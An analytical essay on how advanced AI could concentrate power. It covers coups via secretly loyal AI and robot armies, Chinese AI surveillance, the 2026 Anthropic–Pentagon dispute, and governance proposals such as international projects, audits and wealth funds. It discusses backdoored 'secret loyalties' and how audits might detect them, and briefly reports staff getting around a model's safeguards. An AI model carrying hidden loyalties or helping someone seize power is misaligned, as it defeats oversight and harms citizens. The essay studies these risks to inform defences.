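Many of these dangers depend on AI being turned into real power fairly quickly. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a less dramatic scenario among the possible results of building human-level AI, in which progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, practical effects arrive slowly and governments cope.

A secret private army of robots would be hard to build, because someone would have to obtain metal, motors, explosives and factories without being noticed. Running costs may be less of a problem. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. Running a thousand robots around the clock would cost $432,000 a day at the higher rate and less than $24,000 at the lower one. But no robot on sale in 2025 could replace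 a soldier. Building such an army would therefore probably take longer than spreading a secret loyalty through robots that a government had already ordered.

Officials can obstruct automation too. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Bureaucrats objected, and local governments began to abandon it in 2019.

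Gunitsky also doubts that AI would free a dictator from dependence on other people. Engineers would still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler couldn't judge whether they were doing it honestly. They could delay a warning or hide a threat while they made a deal with his rival. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guards who came to decide who ruled. Russia's government already knows it needs such people. When technology workers began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered them exemptions from conscription and cheaper mortgages.

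This is a strong objection as long as AI needs human engineers. Forethought's scenarios assume that it eventually won't, at least for developing new AI. The disagreement is mostly about timing, and Gunitsky limits his own claim to the foreseeable future. Even while AI still needs engineers, it could reduce the number of people a dictator relies on from many thousands to perhaps a few hundred. Each of them would have more power over him than an ordinary soldier or official does, but he could also watch them more closely and pay them extremely well.

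### Would rivals or companies stop it?

*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that several competing developers are much safer than a single one, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. Naam also wants developers to use their AI to check one another's. Recent evidence supports his view that rivals catch up quickly. The lead has changed hands repeatedly, and open-weight models have trailed the best models by only about six months. If that continues, nobody will have exclusive access to an important capability for long.

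But a coup can be over in days, so a short lead in AI might be enough to carry one out. Rivals with equally good AI would also need some way to intervene. If a president commanded an army of loyal robots, a competing developer could perhaps expose him or try to hack the robots, but it would have no army, and he could send police to close its data centres. Competition is therefore a better defence against exclusive access and secret loyalties than against a head of state whose AI workforce openly obeys him.

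Companies might prevent the state from acquiring that workforce by refusing to supply it. It is unclear whether having more companies would help. There would be more people who could expose a plot, but also more potential accomplices, and a president needs only one willing supplier. If each company independently has a 20% chance of agreeing to build AI that puts him above the law, the chance that at least one agrees is 36% with two companies and 89% with ten.

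A company that refused to help someone seize or keep power might not be able to keep refusing for long. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Gunitsky, Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The order shows how quickly a government can make a leading developer change who has access to its models, although it had nothing to do with a coup.

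Companies may not want to resist, either. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that large technology companies and populist movements both distrust regulators and independent courts, though for different reasons. A head of government who wanted to weaken those institutions might therefore find these companies willing to help, as in the joint route that nonplus ranks among the most likely.

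Concentration of AI in American companies may be a more useful check on foreign rulers than on the American government, which has no foreign supplier to restrain it. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate its flagship data centre, and the American government could cut off that kind of support. Gunitsky compares such companies to the foreign guards whom Byzantine emperors hired because the guards had no local allies. The companies protect a ruler from his subjects but leave him dependent on another government.

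### The danger of falling behind an autocracy

One of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate is an autocracy overtaking the democracies, so a measure meant to reduce the risk could raise it by slowing the democracies. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says the United States needs to stay ahead of China while keeping AI from concentrating too much power in companies and the state, which he considers one of the hardest parts of the problem.

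How much democracies can slow AI development without falling behind depends on the size of their lead. Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by seven months on average. If that gap also held for unreleased models, American developers could lose two months to stricter oversight and still be ahead, but a year's pause that China didn't join would probably end their lead.

Building AI faster doesn't guarantee a lead either. Christiano expects that if developers built very powerful AI with their present security and delayed releasing it, someone might well steal the models or the methods behind them. Better security could therefore do more to preserve a lead than a few extra months of progress, and it wouldn't require anyone to give up oversight.

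Merging the democracies' AI developers to stay ahead of autocracies could make a takeover at home more likely. Suppose a merger cut the chance of an autocracy taking over from 10% to 6%, but raised the chance of a takeover at home from 5% to 10%. The merger would achieve its stated purpose but increase the total risk from 15% to 16%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Whoever seized power in the leading democracy would also gain its lead in AI, and Forethought warns that a large enough lead could give that person effective control over the rest of the world.

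## What does the record of states using AI show about authoritarian risk?

The case for taking AI-enabled coups seriously depends largely on AI systems that nobody has built yet. But governments have used simpler AI to watch and police people for years, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The best evidence comes from China.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress unrest, and whether government demand for it helps Chinese AI companies innovate. The researchers used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. In a database of almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 that police and other public security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang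 province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Still, another factor, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases.

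Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest led the police to buy software. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether they also protest in a particular city, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. Using only the unrest that these predicted, the researchers estimated an effect on purchases of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This method fails if the weather affects purchases in some other way, for example by damaging the local economy. But controlling for local income and tax revenue hardly changed the result, and weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, didn't predict purchases.

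Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favoured protest increased unrest less where police already had more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

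The one-quarter estimate is fairly imprecise, and two of its four versions fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The weather was random, but police chose how much AI to buy, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local government. But a police chief who buys facial recognition may also recruit more informants, which contract records wouldn't show.

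Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of a state needing fewer people to enforce its orders, though the change is far smaller than replacing an army would be.

The companies gained too. After winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

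Winning any government contract might have had the same effect, so Beraja and colleagues compared police suppliers with companies that won contracts from other agencies in similarly troubled places. The police suppliers still produced almost ten more products. When the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, but it was significant in the other versions of the comparison. They think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, since money is one way a contract helps a company innovate.

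The paper concludes that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but it doesn't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that China's AI industry depends mainly on repression. Most of the new products were small improvements rather than major inventions.

None of this required a frontier model in today's sense, since the data end more than two years before GPT-4 came out. It didn't require a dominant supplier either. China had 7,837 facial-recognition companies, of which 1,095 won at least one police contract. A few large companies may have had most of the business, but a company that refused to sell to the police would have been easy to replace. Control over the police was much more concentrated than the supply of the technology, because all these police forces ultimately answered to the Communist Party.

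### Who buys surveillance technology abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China also exports much more surveillance AI than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import it, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in China's other high-technology exports, so the pattern isn't simply due to China trading more with autocracies.

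Imports of surveillance systems tend to come when a country's institutions are already getting worse. The technology did not necessarily cause the decline, because a government that is weakening its courts may buy these systems as part of the same effort.

Many democracies also use AI surveillance. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the political scientist Steven Feldstein found it in at least 75 of 176 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32. Having the technology doesn't make a country authoritarian, and no single country could have stopped its spread by refusing to sell.

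AI also helps governments censor and manipulate what people read. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported in 2023 that people had used generative AI in at least 16 countries to smear opponents, sow doubt or influence public debate. More than 20 countries had laws that required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech. These governments don't need to build a model themselves.

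### What language models add

States can use facial recognition to identify someone in a crowd and language models to analyze what millions of people write. Some of the evidence that they use language models this way comes from the developers' own reports on misuse.

In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The sales material claimed, which OpenAI couldn't confirm, that the tool sent Chinese authorities reports on protests in Western countries. OpenAI believed the tool ran at least partly on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In October 2025, OpenAI described a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who wanted help drafting a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records.

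OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with a progress report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

States have also used leading closed models for harder work. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases.

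The developers are reporting on the use of their own products. They choose which cases to publish, outsiders can't check their logs, and they have a commercial reason to look vigilant. They also see only their own customers, so a police force running an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't appear in any of these reports. The reports therefore probably understate how much states use open-weight models for surveillance.

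Reading everyone's messages with AI could be cheap. If each of a city's ten million people writes 50 messages a day, averaging 20 tokens each, that makes 10 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a plausible price for a small open-weight model, reading them all would cost $1,000 a day. Obtaining the messages would be harder, but many governments can force telephone companies and online platforms to hand them over.

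The model wouldn't need to be very accurate. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people are organising protests, and the model correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would get a list of about 101,000 people, of whom fewer than 1% were organisers. That list would be almost useless to police who needed evidence against each person before making an arrest, but it might be very helpful to police who could detain or threaten anyone they liked. A more accurate model would shorten the list, but whether courts can restrain the police matters more.

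### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States in 2026 tested whether a developer could limit how its own government used its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

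Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore more about who should set the limits than about a particular operation. The department reasonably argued that an elected government should make military decisions, and Amodei publicly accepted this. But a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law is out of date.

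On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

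Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The legal blog Notice & Comment noted that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a rarely invoked law.

The ban on contractors could have done the most damage. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power and hold defence contracts. If the ban had lasted, they might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A government can therefore pressure a developer through the developer's suppliers, and can do so more easily when only a few companies can provide enough computing power.

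### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures later that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also found no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its models. The department could still choose another supplier, but it couldn't impose such broad penalties.

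In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the supply chain designation while it considered the matter. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges interfering in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

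On 25 September the same court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depended on the company's conduct, not its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. By its own account, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the department considered authorised and necessary.

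A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

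On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

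### How much can a developer's refusal achieve?

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were weaker than the dispute might suggest. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department was using Claude or enforce the limits technically, as the California ruling makes clear. The limits mattered because the department wanted formal permission, which an agency willing to break its contract in secret might never have requested.

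A technical limit would be harder to evade, but the appeals court treated Anthropic's ability to build such limits into Claude as a reason to let the department exclude it. While that ruling stands, a developer's ability to restrain the military strengthens the military's legal case for replacing that developer. The department's concern has some merit, because an army shouldn't depend on software that a private company could secretly change for its own purposes, which is a form of the secret loyalties problem. However, Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the California court found that it had no back door into deployed systems.

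The Pentagon could also punish Anthropic more easily because it could turn to other developers. Hegseth told the company that he had "many other vendors" that had never raised its concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified work. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", but said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't stop the Pentagon from getting frontier AI, though it may have made the limits more prominent in the next negotiation.

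Yet Claude wasn't easy to replace. Just after imposing the ban, the department was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and said the two sides were "very close". The government later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Having one of the best models gave Anthropic some bargaining power, even while officials were calling the company a threat.

A sole supplier would have had more bargaining power, but the government would also have had more reason to compel it. Hegseth could threaten to exclude Anthropic because other companies had similar models. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, banning it would have left the military without frontier AI, and he might have used the Defense Production Act instead. As things stood, the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court filing, but only in their personal capacities,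 which didn't commit either company to turning down the same work.

The government had other forms of pressure, such as the Commerce Department's June order on foreign nationals. The courts checked the government more effectively than Anthropic did alone, because a judge could declare the government's actions illegal. But the courts took months to rule and disagreed with each other.

### Which authoritarian uses depend on concentration?

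Most of the repression on record has depended on ordinary technology and weak institutions. Police can already buy facial recognition from many companies and monitor messages with open-weight models, so reducing the number of frontier developers would do little to stop either. Adding developers also wouldn't help people whose courts and newspapers can't restrain the police. Export controls might slow some purchases, but only if China joined in.

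Advanced hacking is different because, until open-weight models catch up, a government usually has to get a new capability from a frontier developer, steal it or train a comparable model itself. Governments that want to replace large numbers of soldiers or officials would probably also need better and more reliable AI than was widely available in 2026. For these uses, it matters how many developers have the best models and who can give them orders.

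## Which arrangements could keep oversight while spreading wealth and power?

Governments could change how many organisations train frontier models, or keep that number the same and change who may use the models, who owns the developers or who can give the developers orders. The most drastic proposal is to merge every Western frontier developer into one project. Officials would then have a single organisation to watch, but whoever commanded it would have the best AI in the West.

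### One project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare merging Western AGI projects into one with keeping several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any work that people can.) They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because a government could also limit racing among several developers by requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

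Pooling Western chips could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Suppose the American lead is seven months and pooling would add five. If China responded by merging its own developers and gained three months, and bureaucracy slowed the American effort by two, the lead would still be seven months. Hadshar and Davidson also consider harsher Chinese responses, such as a blockade of Taiwan, which could cut off TSMC's chips.

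Critics doubt that pooling chips would speed up Western research. A project's pace depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and which ideas to try, and a badly run organisation can make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget. Competition makes it more likely that at least one developer is run well. If the quality of management were a random number between 0 and 1, a single project would average 0.5, while the best of five independent developers would average 0.83. The Manhattan Project is also a poor precedent, because private investors weren't already paying several companies to build atomic bombs. People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome any delay, but only if China didn't use it to catch up.

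Hadshar and Davidson think the greatest harm from a merger would be the concentration of power. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to its rivals, but a single project would not, so outsiders' access would depend on government policy, which a later government could reverse. Secret loyalties would also be harder to find, according to Forethought's work on coups, because only the project's own staff would know the latest techniques for hiding or detecting them, and any AI systems that helped staff search might share the same loyalty.

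They think a government could give several developers good enough security without merging them. They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they say the overall effect is very unclear.

They also give reasons they could be wrong. Perhaps only a merged project could keep its models secure, governments couldn't restrain a race between companies, or China would have too few chips to respond. Somebody might find a robust way to limit a single project's power, or a good merger might be politically easier to achieve than good regulation. The danger from AI itself might also outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They estimate a less than 10% chance that AI with goals its makers didn't intend will cause a catastrophe, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates.

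Evidence since 2024 bears on two of these conditions. China's developers have stayed only months behind, so China probably could respond. But Western governments haven't shown that they can restrain a race, since the European and American laws passed so far don't limit how fast AI is developed.

Some people favour an early, well-designed merger because they think rising costs will eventually leave only one developer anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If customers would spend $100 billion on a generation of models and each developer needed $30 billion to build one, three developers could cover their costs. Competition would probably push prices down, though, so the market might support only two.

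They conclude that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. The details of each design are therefore worth examining.

### A project that only trains

Forethought suggests limiting a single AI project to safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. The project would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Its charter could also bar it from lobbying or investing in media companies.

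Some electricity markets work similarly: one regulated company runs the wires and many others sell power. As in those markets, the wholesale price would affect what customers pay. In the earlier example, a monopolist charged 19 for AI that cost 5 to provide. If the project licensed its model at 14 above cost, customers would still pay at least 19, however much the sellers competed.

The design is also better at limiting prices than at preventing a coup. The project would have the newest models first, and its researchers would probably need AI agents for their own work. Its director could therefore gain exclusive access to the most capable AI unless outsiders could see how the project used its computers.

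### An international project

An international project could make it harder for one government to control the most capable AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modelled on Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network. The new body would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Its members would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, unless the body approved them.

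The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. All countries that kept the rules would share another 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies couldn't vote.

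The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules to train it to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23%, at most 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be at least 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The United States would still need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders.

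The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights.

Shamir's secret sharing could divide the key to those weights among several people. Suppose the key is a number that any two people should be able to recover together. Each person gets a different point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Any two of them can draw the line and find the number, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a more complicated curve, recovering the key could require any six of the nine founders. But a data centre needs usable weights to run the model, so the technique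 protects a stored copy better than a running one.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains why the votes should be fixed and weighted. If votes were allocated by population, a country might gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the United States' voting power per person. The paper also favours a coalition of democracies, partly because of a survey in 24 countries. Overall, 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

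The United States might accept limits on its control in return for money, talented staff and secure supplies of chips. The other founders would have some leverage, since the Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. Countries outside the project would receive some of the profits, paid access to certain models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have little influence if members broke that promise.

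Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. The precedent is less reassuring about the balance of power among members, because a satellite network could never have enabled the United States to overpower the others. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI do what its designers intend.

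Another proposal in the series would take effect only when AI reached defined levels of capability. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time for that. The 1945 San Francisco conference took two months to complete the United Nations Charter, even though it started from an existing draft.

### Companies that anyone can own

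*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and people around the world are encouraged to own shares in them. Governments would set safety rules and give investors more protection against the state seizing their property. The companies would also need stronger corporate governance, and countries could add international agreements where feasible. Bostrom calls the model basically the status quo, or at least something the status quo partly resembles, and doesn't claim great confidence in it.

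According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, foreign governments could invest too. In the paper, Bostrom thinks the model would be robust because it relies on well-tested property rights. It could give countries without a frontier developer a share of the profits, and perhaps less reason to sabotage other countries' developers. It would do less for poor households. If the shares doubled in price, a $100 investment would gain $100 and a $1 million investment would gain $1 million.

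Wide ownership doesn't necessarily spread control. A million small shareholders may find it harder to restrain a chief executive than five large ones. Stronger protection against expropriation could also make a developer harder to govern, because expropriation is the state's last resort.

### Access to models and computing power

Forethought suggests two rules that could stop a leading developer from keeping its capabilities to itself. The developer would have to offer cheap access to models near the frontier, and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a developer that can get the same result with half the calculation has doubled its effective compute.

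Defining the gap by compute instead of a fixed delay makes the rule stricter when a runaway lead is most likely. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, its rivals can buy models that are about a year old, but if automated research shortens that to a month, they can buy models that are about a month old. However, each sale would also give thieves another place to steal a model from and help more developers stay in the race.

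Governments have imposed something similar before. To settle an antitrust case in 1956, the American telephone company AT&T agreed to license thousands of its existing patents, most of them without charge.

A customer who uses a model over the internet can lose access more easily than one who holds a copy of the weights, as the Commerce Department's June order on two Anthropic models showed. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, and reportedly followed a warning to the White House from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that his staff had got around one model's safeguards. A law requiring access would need to specify when officials could suspend it and how quickly a court would review their decision.

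Access to AI can be widened without giving everyone every capability. In its work on coups, Forethought recommends sharing AI's ability to give strategic advice widely, but giving powerful hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems. A developer's employees and auditors should have access to its best AI for AI research, so that executives can't use it to hide secret loyalties. Weapons research should stay restricted, but several parts of government should oversee it.

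Public compute would let people do research without needing a developer's permission. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies, rather than openness at all costs. Existing schemes are much smaller. The American government began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Isambard-AI could match GPT-4's training compute in under four months, but would need more than seven years to match Grok 4's.

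Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips, costing $4.3 billion at $30,000 each, before buildings and electricity. A wealthy government could afford that, though it would have to keep buying chips to stay near the frontier. A smaller cluster could still support researchers who test developers' claims. Officials usually decide who gets time on a public cluster, so the arrangement works best when scientists unconnected to the government decide instead.

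### Buying from several suppliers and auditing them

Buying an army's AI from several developers protects better against secret loyalties than against a president whom every system openly obeys. Forethought therefore also wants to divide command. Junior officers could each control a small group of military robots, so that a general would still need human subordinates. Or several people could have to approve any order to a large group of robots, perhaps with a court able to veto illegal orders. A more speculative suggestion is to ban autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

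Dividing command only at the bottom is a limited safeguard. American missile crews need more than one officer to carry out a nuclear launch, but the president alone can order one. Extra approvals also slow an army down, so commanders will want to remove them in a crisis. Having several AI suppliers would restrain a president more if all their contracts contained the same limits, because he couldn't get around one supplier's refusal just by switching to another.

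Audits could find secret loyalties before a government deployed a system. Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's weights and training data, and ideally the training code and a record of every change to it. Developers could also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, and several people would keep copies. If anyone later changed even one weight, computing the fingerprint again would almost certainly produce a different string.

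A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody trained into the model. To make such a loyalty harder to insert, developers could assign different stages of training to different teams and have several people review all the code. These rules would have to bind senior executives as well, because they are the insiders most able to demand an exception. Researchers also routinely retrain models for experiments, and even with these rules, any of those experiments could produce a version without the usual safeguards.

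The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements are a first step toward oversight, but METR has less access to Anthropic's models than Forethought recommends. A law requiring audits would be harder to abandon than these agreements, although its costs would burden small developers most.

### Sharing the money

A developer that adopts a windfall clause promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) and suggested measuring profits against the size of the world economy. Suppose world output is $110 trillion a year and a developer promises to give away half of any profit above 1% of that, or $1.1 trillion. A profit of $500 billion would fall below that threshold, so the developer would owe nothing. On a profit of $2.1 trillion, it would owe $500 billion.

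The promise costs little when a developer makes it, because such profits are unlikely. But it may do little about wealth inequality for years, because share prices can rise long before profits are high enough to trigger a payment. A developer and its investors might also renegotiate it, much as OpenAI replaced its limit on investors' profits before the limit had made any difference.

A public wealth fund can own shares from the start, so that citizens gain when share prices rise. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a fund that would receive half the stock of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). He estimated that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, which is about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

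Most of the money couldn't come from the best-known AI start-ups. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $1.2 trillion, at valuations of $1.4 trillion and $965 billion. The rest would have to come mainly from much larger companies with AI sales, such as Google's parent. Sanders told AP that the public wouldn't lose money if the AI boom ended, since it would have paid nothing for the shares. The fund's payments could still shrink, though. If the shares fell by half, 5% of the fund would be about $500 a person.

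The larger problem is that a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares. The government would also have as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The plan would spread ownership across the whole population but give one small group great influence over every leading American developer. A president who filled the commission with allies could use it to weaken the companies' resistance to him.

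Public ownership doesn't require this. Norway's fund holds no more than 10% of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The American government bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel without taking a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Trump has said he might do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic. A fund with small stakes or non-voting shares could pay citizens without changing who controls the companies, though smaller stakes would mean smaller payments.

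Even a fund without voting rights could weaken oversight, because a government that owns part of a developer loses money if strict rules reduce the developer's value. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper that the company's chief executive called a starting point. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns more generally that leading companies could help write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

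TAG24 gives Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. Canada has gone further in practice. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* reports that the government plans to put C$25 billion into a fund that can buy shares in Canadian AI companies, among others, but that the fund had no executives or board when the government described it in November. Canada has also agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* quotes Canada's AI minister as saying the investment gave Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", so the government evidently wants influence as well as a financial return.

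If a country has no major AI developer, a fund that buys only domestic shares would capture little of the world's AI profits. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study an AI fund, but the government hasn't explained how it would pay for one, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. The fund could buy foreign shares, as Bostrom's model would encourage, but Malaysia would then depend on foreign governments to respect its ownership.

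### Balancing power when rules may fail

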